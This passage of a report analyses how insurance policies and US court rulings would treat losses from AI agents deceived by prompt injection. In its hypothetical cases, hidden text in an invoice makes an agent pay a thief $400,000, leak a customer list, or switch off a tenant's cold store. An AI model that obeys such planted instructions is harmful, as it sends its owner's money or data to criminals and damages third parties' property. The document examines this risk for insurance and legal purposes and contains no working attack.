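| Stolen funds | Sometimes, up to a sublimit | Main cover | If a client lost the money | No | If investors sue |
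| Destroyed data and lost income | Main cover | Rarely | If a client lost the data | Rarely | If investors sue |
| Harm to clients from bad work | Only after a security event | No | Main cover | Only injury or damage | Rarely |
| Fraud through the firm's own channel | Possibly | Rarely | Possibly | Rarely | If investors sue |
| Injury or property damage | Usually excluded | No | Usually excluded | Main cover | Usually excluded |
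| Regulatory investigations and fines | Main cover for privacy cases | No | Sometimes | No | Investigations of directors |
| Claims against directors | No | No | No | No | Main cover |

Fraud through the firm's own channel is the hardest loss to match to a policy. In the bunq test, the bank's assistant showed a customer a phishing message inside the bank's app. If a customer had believed the message and lost money, the bank's crime insurer could have said that nobody stole anything from the bank. The bank would have needed a policy that covers claims by customers, and its insurers could then have argued over whether the assistant had suffered a security failure or just given bad service.

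If an agent deletes a client's order records, a general liability policy may not cover the loss. These policies typically cover damage to tangible property, and standard US wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible.

### The words that planted text strains

Cyber policies usually pay only after a security or privacy event. Most require a specific kind of event, such as unauthorised access by an employee who steals data, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An agent, however, can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, said that "the harder cases are where there is no conventional attacker" and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials. Prompt injection falls between those cases and a conventional hack, because there is an attacker but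 the credentials are valid.

Courts have considered whether an email can count as unauthorised access, though under other kinds of policy. Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Is an Email Scam Causing a Business to Lose Clients Money Covered* quotes a ruling against an accounting firm that had followed a fraudster's emailed instructions. The court found no support for the idea that "sending an email, without more", was an unauthorised entry into the recipient's computer system. A cyber insurer would cite this ruling against the wholesaler. The wholesaler could answer that a planted instruction does more than an ordinary email, because it takes over a program that can make payments.

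The problem is smaller for leaked data. Many cyber policies treat the wrongful disclosure of personal information as an event in its own right, so the policyholder needn't show that anyone broke in. Zhu considers data theft through prompt injection one of the best fits for cyber insurance. Claims Journal reports a statement by the insurer QBE that losses stay within a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That should reassure a firm whose customer list leaks, but it doesn't settle whether an agent acting on a false invoice counts as a conventional incident.

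A common crime policy wording requires the loss to follow directly from someone's using a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. If the wholesaler's agent reads an invoice, consults a supplier file and then schedules a payment, the insurer can argue that the agent's steps came between the fraud and the loss, so the loss was not direct. The insurer may also say that the wholesaler parted with its money voluntarily, since its own agent placed the order with its own login. Some crime policies exclude voluntary payments even when the policyholder was tricked into making them.

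Technology E&O insurance covers claims arising from a "wrongful act", typically a negligent act, error or omission in supplying technology products or services. The wholesaler sells timber and bricks, so this cover matters mainly to the developer of its agent. If the wholesaler sued, the developer's insurer would probably pay for a defence, but it might question whether the developer had made any error, since the agent may have worked as designed and every similar product on the market could have the same weakness. If the developer had guaranteed that the agent would resist all planted text, its policy might also exclude claims based on that guarantee.

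General liability policies require bodily injury or property damage, usually from an accident. Zhu calls them a poor fit for purely financial losses from bad digital output. They would matter if, for example, planted text led an agent that manages a building to switch off a tenant's cold store and the tenant's stock spoiled. The stock is tangible property, so the claim looks fairly ordinary unless the policy has an AI exclusion.

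D&O policies also use the term "wrongful act", but it refers to how managers ran the company. Fenwick lists lawsuits by investors who say a company misstated what its AI could do. If a listed company had told investors that its agents were secure, and one of them then gave away the company's cash, the investors' claim would be about that statement, while the theft would remain a crime or cyber loss.

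The policies also differ in which event must fall within the policy period. Zhu notes that the liability parts of cyber policies often cover claims made during that period, while general liability usually covers injury or damage that happened during it. A single incident can therefore fall in different policy years for different insurers.

### Four rulings on forged emails

The four closest court decisions concern thieves who tricked people into sending money. All come from US federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states and apply the relevant state's law to insurance contracts. These courts can reach different results from nearly identical wording.

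In the Fifth Circuit's *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), criminals phoned an employee in Scotland of Apache, an oil company, and asked to change the bank details of Petrofac, a supplier. The employee asked for a request on Petrofac's letterhead. A week later, an email with a signed letter attached arrived from petrofacltd.com, but Petrofac's real domain was petrofac.com. Another employee checked the change by calling the number on the forged letter. Apache then paid about $7 million of genuine Petrofac invoices into the criminals' account. It recovered much of the money and claimed a loss of about $2.4 million.

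The trial judge had found for Apache because the email was a substantial factor in the loss. The appeals court reversed, calling the email "merely incidental" to a payment that Apache had authorised. A misdirected phone check, a supervisor's approval and the supplier's real invoices all came between the email and the loss. The court also worried that nearly every modern fraud involves a computer at some point, so a broad reading would turn computer-fraud cover into cover for fraud in general.

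It based that concern on the Ninth Circuit's July 2016 decision in *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*. Pestmaster had hired a contractor to pay its payroll taxes and let the contractor draw money from its account for that purpose, but the contractor kept the money. The court read "fraudulently cause a transfer" to require an unauthorised transfer, and Pestmaster had authorised these. It sent one question back to the trial court, about $11,991.89 that the contractor had allegedly taken without permission.

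The policyholder won in the Second Circuit's *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018). Medidata's employees received emails that seemed to come from a senior member of the company, and they wired about $4.8 million the same day. Medidata's policy defined computer fraud differently from Apache's. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Finds Commercial Crime Coverage* explains that the fraud had to result from a "Computer Violation", which included the fraudulent entry of data into a computer system and changes to its data or program logic.

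The insurer argued that only hacking qualified, and Medidata conceded that nobody had hacked it. But the court held that the thieves had put code into the email system that made it display a false sender. It also held that the employees' actions didn't break the chain of causation, because they thought they were following a superior's orders. Medidata kept a judgment of about $5.8 million, including interest.

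Lawyers disagreed about how broadly this ruling applies. Insurance Journal's *Impact of Court Ruling Chubb Unit’s Crime Policy Covers ‘Spoofed’ Wire Transfer* (2018) quotes one who called it an "aberration" because the policy's wording was unusual. The ruling is also a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts. Joshua Gold, who represented a policyholders' group in the case, welcomed it for rejecting arguments that would undermine the purpose of computer-fraud insurance.

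A week later, Judge Moore (2018) ruled for a Michigan toolmaker in *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, a case much like the wholesaler's. A thief posing as the company's Chinese supplier emailed new bank details, and the company, which had no procedure for checking them, sent about $834,000. The insurer said this wasn't a direct loss, because the company owed the supplier that money anyway. Moore replied that if a thief snatches a five-dollar bill from someone who is about to repay a debt with it, the debtor has still lost five dollars.

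The insurer also argued that the fraud had to make a computer do something. Moore found no such requirement in the policy and observed that the insurer could have written one. The loss was still direct even though the company's staff had checked the supplier's progress, chosen which invoices to pay, typed in the account number and approved the transfer. According to Midpage, which summarises court decisions, the insurer's three exclusions also failed, including one for data typed in by authorised staff.

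Travelers (2018) asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling confused a "direct" loss with proximate cause, the looser test that courts use in injury lawsuits, and left insurers unsure which test applied to which part of a policy. The decision stood, and another appeals court later followed it.

In *Ernst & Haas Management Co. v. Hiscox, Inc.* (2022), the court that had decided *Pestmaster* considered a clerk who had wired $200,000 on emailed orders from someone posing as the head of the firm. The clerk grew suspicious only at a third request, for $470,000. Judge VanDyke limited *Pestmaster* to embezzlement, in which someone steals money that the victim entrusted to them. He reasoned that starting a transfer is different from authorising it, and that it would be circular to hold that "this fraud became “authorized” precisely when it succeeded". The ruling came early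 in the case, so the court assumed that the company's account of the facts was true.

The later decisions favour policyholders, and their reasoning is better. Apache authorised the payments only because the thieves deceived it. But no court has overruled the Apache decision, so a wholesaler whose policy falls under Texas law would find it harder to recover its loss than one in Michigan or California with the same wording.

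### Is a deceived agent more like an employee or a computer?

A policyholder can argue that an injected agent is a hacked computer. The insurer in American Tooling wanted proof that the fraud had made a computer do something, and planted text does that. The loss also involves none of the human steps that defeated Apache's claim. If the wholesaler's agent reads a hidden instruction and pays the thief, no employee has made a phone call, approved a change or looked at an account number. On this argument, the loss is more direct than any in the four rulings.

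The insurer can reply that nobody altered the agent's program, and that the thief sent an invoice to an agent whose job is to read invoices from strangers. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2015, in a case about false medical claims submitted to an insurer's computer system. According to Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision For Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2017), the court held that cover for "fraudulent entry" of data applied to unauthorised access, not to false information from an authorised user.

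The Second Circuit said that case didn't defeat Medidata's claim because the medical fraud involved computers only incidentally, since the company happened to process claims electronically rather than on paper. The attack on Medidata, by contrast, worked by making the email system itself show a false sender.

The same distinction is useful for agents. A forged letter with a false account number could deceive a clerk reading it on paper, so it resembles the false medical claims. Hidden text telling an AI system to skip a check would at most puzzle a clerk who found it on paper. It works only because of how the software processes text, so it is closer to the attack on Medidata. Courts have already drawn this distinction, but none has applied it to an AI agent.

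Comparing the agent to an employee can also help the policyholder. OpenAI has said that the most effective injections resemble social engineering, which is also the subject of most court decisions on deceived staff. If a clerk who pays a thief hasn't authorised the payment for the company, an agent that pays a thief arguably hasn't either. The insurer would cite Pestmaster and argue that the wholesaler gave its agent standing authority to pay. But the contractor in Pestmaster stole the money itself, whereas the wholesaler's agent kept nothing and was deceived by an outsider.

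Cover for fraudulent payment instructions often requires that an employee relied on them in good faith, and an agent isn't an employee. In the VanDyke case, the policy's funds-transfer section covered, among other things, instructions that appeared to come from an employee. A letter that appears to come from Harlow Timber wouldn't fit that part of the definition, whether a person or a program read it.

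The claim may be stronger in one respect because software made the payment. Mealey's (2018) reports that Aqua Star, a seafood importer, lost its case because an authorised employee had made the transfers, even though spoofed emails had tricked that employee. Aqua Star's policy excluded losses from data entered by a natural person with authority to use its system. Software isn't a natural person, so if the wholesaler had the same exclusion, it would probably apply to a clerk who typed in a thief's account number but not to an agent that did so. The insurer surely didn't intend that result, but courts generally read exclusions narrowly.

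In one case the thieves did deceive a machine. InComm sold vouchers that customers could load onto prepaid cards by calling an automated phone system. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms No Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision Of Insurance Policy* describes how cardholders exploited a coding error to increase their balances, which cost InComm $11.4 million. The Eleventh Circuit (2018) affirmed that InComm's computer-fraud policy did not cover the loss.

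InComm lost its case, although the court accepted one of its arguments. King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Delivers Partial Victory for Policyholders* reports that manipulating the automated system by phone counted as using a computer. That should help the wholesaler, because it means a thief can "use" a computer just by giving it input it was built to accept. But InComm's loss didn't "result directly" from the fraud, according to Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Computer Fraud Provision Does Not Apply* (2018). The court found that the loss occurred later, when a bank paid merchants for the cardholders' purchases. An injected payment has no such later step, since the wholesaler loses its money when the bank sends it.

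A policyholder can reasonably compare the agent to a computer under attack or to an employee who was fooled, whichever fits its policy. An insurer would weaken its position if it rejected the first comparison under one section of the policy and the second under another.

### The same $400,000, lost three ways

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes its five payments of $80,000 to the wrong account for one of these reasons:

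- **A hidden instruction.** A thief emails an invoice with hidden text, and the agent follows it and sends Harlow's money to the thief's account.
- **A poisoned supplier record.** A thief emails a forged letter in Harlow's name. A clerk believes it and changes the account number in Harlow's record, and eight weeks later the agent starts paying the new account.
- **An unprompted error.** The agent copies the account number of a former supplier, which has since gone bankrupt, so the wholesaler can't get the money back.

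The wholesaler's crime policy has the same terms as in the earlier examples: a $2 million limit, a $25,000 retention and a $100,000 sublimit for fraudulent payment instructions. We assume that it also covers computer fraud up to the full limit, with the same wording as the American Tooling policy, and that it covers fraudulent instructions only when they deceive an employee. We also assume that the five payments count as one loss.

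| | Hidden instruction | Poisoned record | Unprompted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: was there a security event? | Disputed | Probably not, unless the thief broke into the files | No |
| Crime: was it computer fraud? | Probably | Yes on American Tooling's reasoning, no on Apache's | No, because nobody committed fraud |
| Crime: did instructions deceive an employee? | No | Yes, the clerk | No |
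| General liability | No | No | No |
| What the crime insurer pays | $375,000 or nothing | $375,000 or $100,000 | Nothing |

The claim for the hidden-instruction loss is close to all or nothing. If a court accepts that it was computer fraud, the insurer pays everything above the retention. If not, the smaller cover doesn't apply either, because no person was fooled. The claim for the poisoned-record loss is less likely to be paid in full, because the facts are nearly those of Apache: a clerk changed a supplier's details, and the payments matched genuine invoices. The eight-week delay also weakens the case for full payment. But because the clerk was deceived, the wholesaler has a fairly safe claim to $100,000 under the smaller cover.

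The result would change again if the thief had altered Harlow's record in a slightly different way, even though the record would contain the same false number and the agent would behave the same way. If the thief had broken into the wholesaler's file system and typed in the new number, the cyber insurer would have an obvious security event, and hardly anyone would deny that it was computer fraud. If the clerk had been the thief's accomplice, the wholesaler would have to claim under employee theft cover, which many crime policies offer in a separate section.

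The unprompted error leaves the wholesaler with almost no way to recover its loss. Its best remaining option is a claim against the developer, whose technology E&O insurance might respond because the error came from its product. In the earlier example, however, the developer's contract limited its liability to $12,000. That is probably less than the retention on the developer's policy, so the developer would pay the full amount itself.

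These differences make evidence important. Moore notes that under Michigan law the policyholder has to prove that its policy covers the loss, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the email with the hidden text has disappeared and the agent's log shows only the payments, the wholesaler may be unable to prove that its loss was a fraud, and would then have no claim even though the true facts would support one for $375,000.

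### Sublimits and insurers who blame each other

A policy may cover a loss only up to a low limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article, describes a company with $5 million of cyber cover that might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. If the wholesaler had those terms and a leak cost it $2 million, it would bear at least $1.5 million itself.

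A company can also mistake cover for one part of an incident for cover for all of it. Leung and colleagues describe a fake video of an executive that persuades a company to send money. An add-on to the company's cyber policy might pay for the response to the deepfake, but whether the company recovers the money would still depend on the wording of its crime policy. Similarly, a wholesaler's endorsement for "AI incidents" could pay for investigators and lawyers but not for the missing $400,000.

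When losses fall under two policies, the policyholder bears two retentions and faces two sets of caps. Suppose one planted email makes the agent send a thief $400,000 and the customer list. Notifying customers and investigating the leak costs another $150,000, and the cyber policy has a $50,000 retention.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Policy | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen money, with the sublimit | $400,000 | Crime | $100,000 |
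| Response to the data leak | $150,000 | Cyber | $100,000 |
| Total | $550,000 | | $200,000 |

The wholesaler bears the other $350,000 even though both insurers accepted the claim, and they might not accept it. The crime insurer could argue that the real cause was a security failure, while the cyber insurer could argue that there was no failure because the agent used valid credentials. Many policies also pay only after any other insurance has paid, so two insurers may each insist that the other pay first. Leung and colleagues add that coverage for some losses depends on anti-stacking terms, which stop a policyholder from adding together the limits of several policies.

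For the agent's developer, the usual dispute would be over whether cyber or technology E&O insurance applies. If a flaw in its product leaks a client's data, the cyber insurer can call the leak faulty work and the E&O insurer can call it a security breach. Combined policies reduce this risk because the developer deals with one insurer. Zhu names products from Chubb and Beazley that put technology, media and cyber cover into a single form. If the sections of a combined policy have different caps, the developer and the insurer can still argue over which section applies.

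Zhu recommends that policies state in advance how insurers will divide a loss with mixed causes. A fixed division might give the wholesaler less than it could win in court, but the wholesaler would know the amount before it had to pay Harlow a second time. The Infosecurity Magazine article suggests an easier step: before renewal, check the company's worst imaginable AI incident against every policy and ask which insurer would respond first. The wholesaler could give its broker the three versions of the $400,000 loss and ask both insurers to answer in writing.

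## What have insurers written into and out of their policies?

Written answers from the wholesaler's insurers would apply only until renewal, when an insurer can offer different terms. Insurers are now changing their terms quickly. Some exclude losses connected with AI, some sell cover that explicitly mentions AI, and many still use wording that predates AI agents.

### From silent cyber to silent AI

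In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and disabled computers at companies around the world. Some victims claimed under property policies, which insurers had priced mainly for risks such as fire and storms. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts applied, because Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024.

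Insurers call this unplanned exposure "silent cyber". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, dates the problem to hacking and data breaches about twenty years ago, while Leung and colleagues say the concept emerged after NotPetya. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks, then told its insurers to state whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses, starting with property policies in 2020.

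Lyons thinks insurers are repeating the pattern with AI, but faster, by adding exclusions to ordinary policies while a separate market for AI cover develops.

The comparison with silent cyber is limited. Leung and colleagues explain that the question in silent cyber is usually whether a cyber event led to some other kind of loss. With AI, an insurer may also have to decide whether the AI caused the loss, was the tool someone used, was the product that failed, or was merely present. The wholesaler's agent could fit any of these descriptions. A thief used it, its developer arguably sold a faulty product, and a clerk might have believed the same forged letter without the agent.

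No organization with authority like Lloyd's has yet required a whole market to state whether its policies cover or exclude AI losses. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are adopting wording that expressly covers AI across major commercial lines, while US insurers still focus on exclusions. A company that buys insurance in both countries could therefore have the same loss covered in one and excluded in the other.

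### ISO's optional exclusions

Most US insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements (clauses that change a standard policy) on generative AI. They affect only the policies to which an insurer attaches them. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording.

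| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" covers wrongs such as libel and publishing material that violates someone's privacy. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI to include any "machine-based learning system or model" that can "create content or responses". The word "responses" could cover even a factory camera system that answers "pass" or "fail". However, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents, contrasts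 generative AI with AI that processes data and makes decisions. The wholesaler's agent falls within the definition on any reading.

The forms make no difference to the stolen $400,000, because general liability insurance wouldn't have paid for it anyway. They matter more to a company whose agent runs a building and spoils a tenant's stock. They could also matter for a leaked customer list, although many general liability policies already exclude data breaches.

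PropertyCasualty360 describes the endorsements in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says they only clarify the standard policy, which was not written with injuries from generative AI in mind. It also says that attaching them will generally reduce coverage, because nothing specifically excluded such injuries before. A policyholder without the endorsement would quote the second description and argue that insurers wouldn't need a new exclusion if the old policy didn't cover the loss. That argument is reasonable, but an insurer can reply that drafters often add a clause just to avoid a dispute.

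The number of policies that now carry the exclusions is hard to establish. In August, Rosanes (2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Admitted insurers, meaning those licensed by a state, offered no replacement product. Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that the exclusion was on thousands of commercial general liability (CGL) policies by September. Even several thousand would be a small share of all CGL policies in the United States.

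That looks slower than George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted when he told Big "I" that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells cover to companies that the exclusions affect, so he had a reason to expect rapid adoption. Still, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. McMullin thinks these filings will probably lead to adoption.

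Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an earlier version of the article, adds that policyholders may have the most influence over how far the exclusions spread, through what they buy and how they negotiate. Builders among the wholesaler's customers have another reason to negotiate. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that a gap left by CG 40 47 can affect a builder's compliance with its contracts and its eligibility to bid for work, even without a claim.

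### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The US insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further, with an exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. Fiduciary insurance covers people who manage employee benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog for policyholders, the exclusion bars claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of four things:

- any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI
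- statements or disclosures about AI
- alleged violations of laws on AI
- demands to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks

The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes a definition of AI that starts with "any machine-based system" and isn't limited to generative models, so it would arguably cover a spam filter.

An E&O policy with this exclusion would be close to useless to the developer of the wholesaler's agent, since the agent is the developer's product. A listed company that had told investors its agents were secure would have the same problem with its D&O policy, because the investors' lawsuit would concern both the use of AI and a statement about it.

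The exclusion also applies to use of AI "by any person or entity", in the wording that Big "I" quotes, which appears to include criminals. If a thief uses a chatbot to write a convincing letter, and clients sue a firm whose staff believed it, the firm's insurer could invoke the exclusion even though the firm itself used no AI. The plain wording favours the insurer, although a court might hesitate to accept this reading, because so much fraud now involves AI that the exclusion would remove most of the cover for it.

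Leung and colleagues list AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia among the other insurers that have filed exclusions, and add that the forms aren't always public. Fenwick reports that "absolute" exclusions have also reached employment practices insurance, which covers claims by staff.

A policy can also lose cover without any clause that mentions AI. Fenwick calls this "quiet" erosion, and lists revised base forms, narrower definitions and application questions among the ways it happens. Suppose a renewed cyber policy defines unauthorised access as access with stolen credentials. A doctored invoice that misleads an agent would no longer qualify, and the wholesaler might not notice the change until it made a claim.

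### Lower caps at QBE and Beazley

In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers QBE and Beazley had drafted wording to limit certain AI-related claims under cyber policies. According to Life Insurance International, a QBE policy with up to $5 million of cover would pay only about $250,000, or 5% of the limit, for "LLMjacking". LLMjacking means breaking into a company's account with a model provider and running up charges that the company must pay. The broker Assured (2026) gives LLMjacking and regulatory fines for misuse of AI as the early examples of such caps.

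Neither LLMjacking nor a fine under AI rules is prompt injection, so headlines about insurers capping AI claims don't show that they have capped claims for it. In July 2025, QBE (2025) announced cover for LLMjacking and such fines as a new response to emerging risks. Capped cover of this kind can be a cut or an improvement, depending on a company's old policy. A $250,000 cap is a cut if the old policy would have paid a $600,000 bill run up by a thief with a stolen password, but an improvement if it would have paid nothing.

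The boundary with injection is also less clear than the definition suggests. A QBE risk guide includes manipulating a model's outputs to serve malicious content, particularly when this causes abnormal use of computing resources. An insurer might try to put an injected agent under that heading and apply the lower cap, but the guide is advice on prevention, and a court would look at the policy.

### How far does "arising out of" reach?

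Both ISO and Berkley use the phrase "arising out of". An attack with planted text always involves a human criminal as well as a model, so the policyholder would want to argue that the loss arose out of the crime.

US courts often give the phrase a much wider meaning than the "direct" loss that crime policies require. In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Supreme Court of Texas took it to mean that the harm wouldn't have happened without the thing in question, even if that thing wasn't the direct cause. New York's highest court used a similar test in *Mount Vernon v. Creative Housing* (1996). The victim of an assault had sued a building's owner for poor security, and the owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. The court applied the exclusion even though the owner's alleged fault was carelessness, because there would have been no claim without the assault.

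Suppose a building company's AI agent controls a tenant's cold store, and a criminal sends it a notice containing hidden text. The agent switches off the cooling and the tenant's food spoils. The criminal is to blame, but the hidden text could do no damage until a model read it. Under the reasoning in those two cases, the damage arises out of generative AI and CG 40 47 excludes it. Whether the exclusion applies is less certain when the model plays a smaller part in causing the damage.

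| How the food spoils | Does the damage arise out of generative AI? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent switch off the cooling | Almost certainly |
| A forged maintenance notice, with no hidden text, persuades the agent | Probably |
| The agent summarises the forged notice, and a manager switches off the cooling | Disputed |
| A criminal writes the notice with a chatbot, and a manager who uses no AI believes it | On a literal reading, yes |

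The building company could argue that a human manager would also have believed the forged notice, so the AI made no difference. It might test this by showing the notice to experienced managers. The insurer would answer that the agent did switch off the cooling, whatever a manager might have done.

The chatbot example is awkward because CG 40 47 doesn't specify whose AI has to be involved. An assault exclusion that ISO released in the same set of forms applies to assault "committed by anyone" and to failures to prevent it. A policyholder could argue that ISO's drafters knew how to include outsiders' acts and chose not to for AI. The insurer could reply that an exclusion that doesn't limit whose AI is involved has no need to mention outsiders. The wording probably favors the insurer. But agents and insurers have discussed the form as a response to businesses' own use of generative AI, so many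 of them would be surprised if it also applied to outsiders' AI.

The law in some states is more favorable to policyholders. In California's *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down a pistol's trigger, and the gun went off when he drove over rough ground. His homeowner's policy excluded car accidents, but the insurer still had to pay because altering the pistol was an independent cause of the injury. The criminal's deception wouldn't be an independent cause, since it worked only through the model. A missing temperature alarm might qualify, because an alarm would have saved the food whatever stopped the cooling.

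Missing records can help the policyholder under these exclusions, because the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the building company kept no record of what its agent told the manager, the insurer may be unable to connect the damage to AI. A company could therefore improve its position under one policy by not keeping the logs it would need to claim under another.

### What the new AI policies promise

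Leung and colleagues list 14 products and endorsements that explicitly offer some cover for AI. Many come from managing general agents, companies that design and sell policies while insurers carry the risk. The descriptions below come from Leung and colleagues' catalogue and, for Testudo, from Big "I".

| Product | What its public description offers | Injection or retrieval poisoning named there? |
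|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures, up to $25 million | No |
| AIUC | Liability for agents' hallucinations, copyright infringement and data leaks, up to $50 million | No |
| Testudo | Liability for AI errors, infringement, defamation, injury, damage and data disclosure | No |
| Munich Re aiSure | Backing for a vendor's guarantee of how well its AI performs | No |
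| Coalition | An AI endorsement to its cyber policy, and separate help after deepfakes | No |
| AXA XL | A generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy | No |

These are summaries of marketing material, so the full policies may well be more specific. A general phrase such as "agent failure" could cover a payment caused by prompt injection without naming it, depending on how the policy defines failure. If failure meant behaviour that departs from the agent's specification, an agent that correctly copied a false account number from a supplier file might not have failed, and the loss might not be covered.

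A more basic problem for the wholesaler is that Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell liability insurance, and the $400,000 was the wholesaler's own money. Testudo says its cover for AI errors concerns "financial loss suffered by a third party". A company could buy an AI policy because it feared this kind of theft and then find that the policy did not cover it.

Testudo's cover fits a leaked customer list better. It applies to unintentional disclosure of protected information "through inclusion in AI outputs". If planted text makes the agent email the list to a thief, the list is in something the agent wrote. But if the text makes the agent change the settings of the folder holding the list so that anyone can open it, the list never appears in an output, and the insurer could refuse the claim.

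The agent's developer couldn't buy Testudo's policy because Testudo chose not to insure companies that sell generative AI or customise models to build applications. Munich Re's aiSure is meant for vendors. A vendor promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the promise. This has worked since 2018 for model drift, the gradual decline in accuracy as conditions diverge from a model's training data, but it is poorly suited to a rare theft. The wholesaler handles 24,000 invoices a year. If the developer had guaranteed that its agent would process 99.5% of them correctly, five payments to a thief would leave the agent 99.98% accurate, and the guarantee would pay nothing.

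Cover in a cyber policy may be more useful to the wholesaler because cyber policies can pay for the policyholder's own losses. Leung and colleagues say Coalition has included its AI wording in its base policy since 2025. AXA XL introduced its endorsement in October 2024. But Fenwick warns that an endorsement listing particular AI events can narrow a policy as well as clarify it, because an insurer may argue that unlisted events aren't covered.

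### The matrix of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues also tried to map the whole market in a study dated May 2026 and revised in June. They compared 55 threats to AI systems with a total of 26 products, older types of policy and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, with language models helping to find sources. Where the three still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

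For 969 combinations, they found no public position or the question didn't apply. Of the other 461, they coded 52.7% as affirmative, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. The rows for planted text and retrieval poisoning look like this, with a dash for no public position:

| Product, policy or exclusion | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | RAG poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla, AIUC, Testudo, Munich Re aiSure | Affirmative | Affirmative | Affirmative |
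| Hiscox and Chaucer (hallucination cover) | – | Affirmative | – |
| Vouch (cover for technology start-ups) | – | – | Affirmative |
| Coalition AI endorsement | – | Silent | Affirmative |
| Coalition deepfake endorsement | Silent | – | – |
| AXA XL endorsement | Silent | – | – |
| Standard cyber | Affirmative | – | Silent |
| Technology E&O | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| D&O | – | Silent | – |
| ISO exclusions | Excluded | – | – |
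| Berkley's D&O, E&O and fiduciary exclusion | – | Excluded | Excluded |
| Exclusions filed by AIG and others | Excluded | – | – |
| Exclusions for architects and engineers | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Exclusions expected from large insurers | Silent | – | – |

The matrix shows what insurers publicly claim to cover, not what they have paid or would pay. The code is affirmative if a product page names a threat or uses a phrase broad enough to include it. Leung and colleagues say that a stricter test based on policy wording would produce far fewer affirmative codes.

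The cells match the paper's totals, but several are hard to explain. The paper codes standard cyber insurance as affirmative for prompt injection, yet its own example of a silent position is the doubt over whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access under a cyber policy. It records no position for standard cyber and indirect injection, the form of attack most likely to harm a business. It codes ISO's exclusion as applying to direct injection but not indirect, although ISO's definition of generative AI gives no reason to treat them differently. The paper says that it coded the ISO forms narrowly and that they probably exclude much more in practice. An underwriter would be unwise to rely on any single cell.

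Crime insurance is the main cover for stolen money, but it has no code in any of these three rows. A wholesaler using the matrix to choose cover would find four AI products marked "affirmative" for its problem and might overlook crime insurance, the policy most likely to pay. The catalogue also omits some insurers, such as the cyber specialist Cowbell, and records no position on injection for the AI liability policy that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched for small businesses in March 2026.

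The 52.7% is compatible with Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in. The matrix gives every product the same weight, however many companies have bought it, while one exclusion in a widely used form can change thousands of policies at once. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, also reports Kenneally's view that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally founded a company that aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so some alarm helps her business.

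Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports in November that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and E&O policies but that most clients haven't checked their cover. CSIS, a US think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are in effect regulating AI "by withdrawal", because many businesses can't do what they can't insure. That seems overstated for planted text, since companies that don't know about an exclusion can hardly be holding back because of it.

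Insurers also don't seem to choose which AI risks to cover by how often they occur. Leung and colleagues cite their companion study of 3,054 incidents, in which model drift had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril, had three affirmative codes.

### Will injection losses move from cyber to AI policies?

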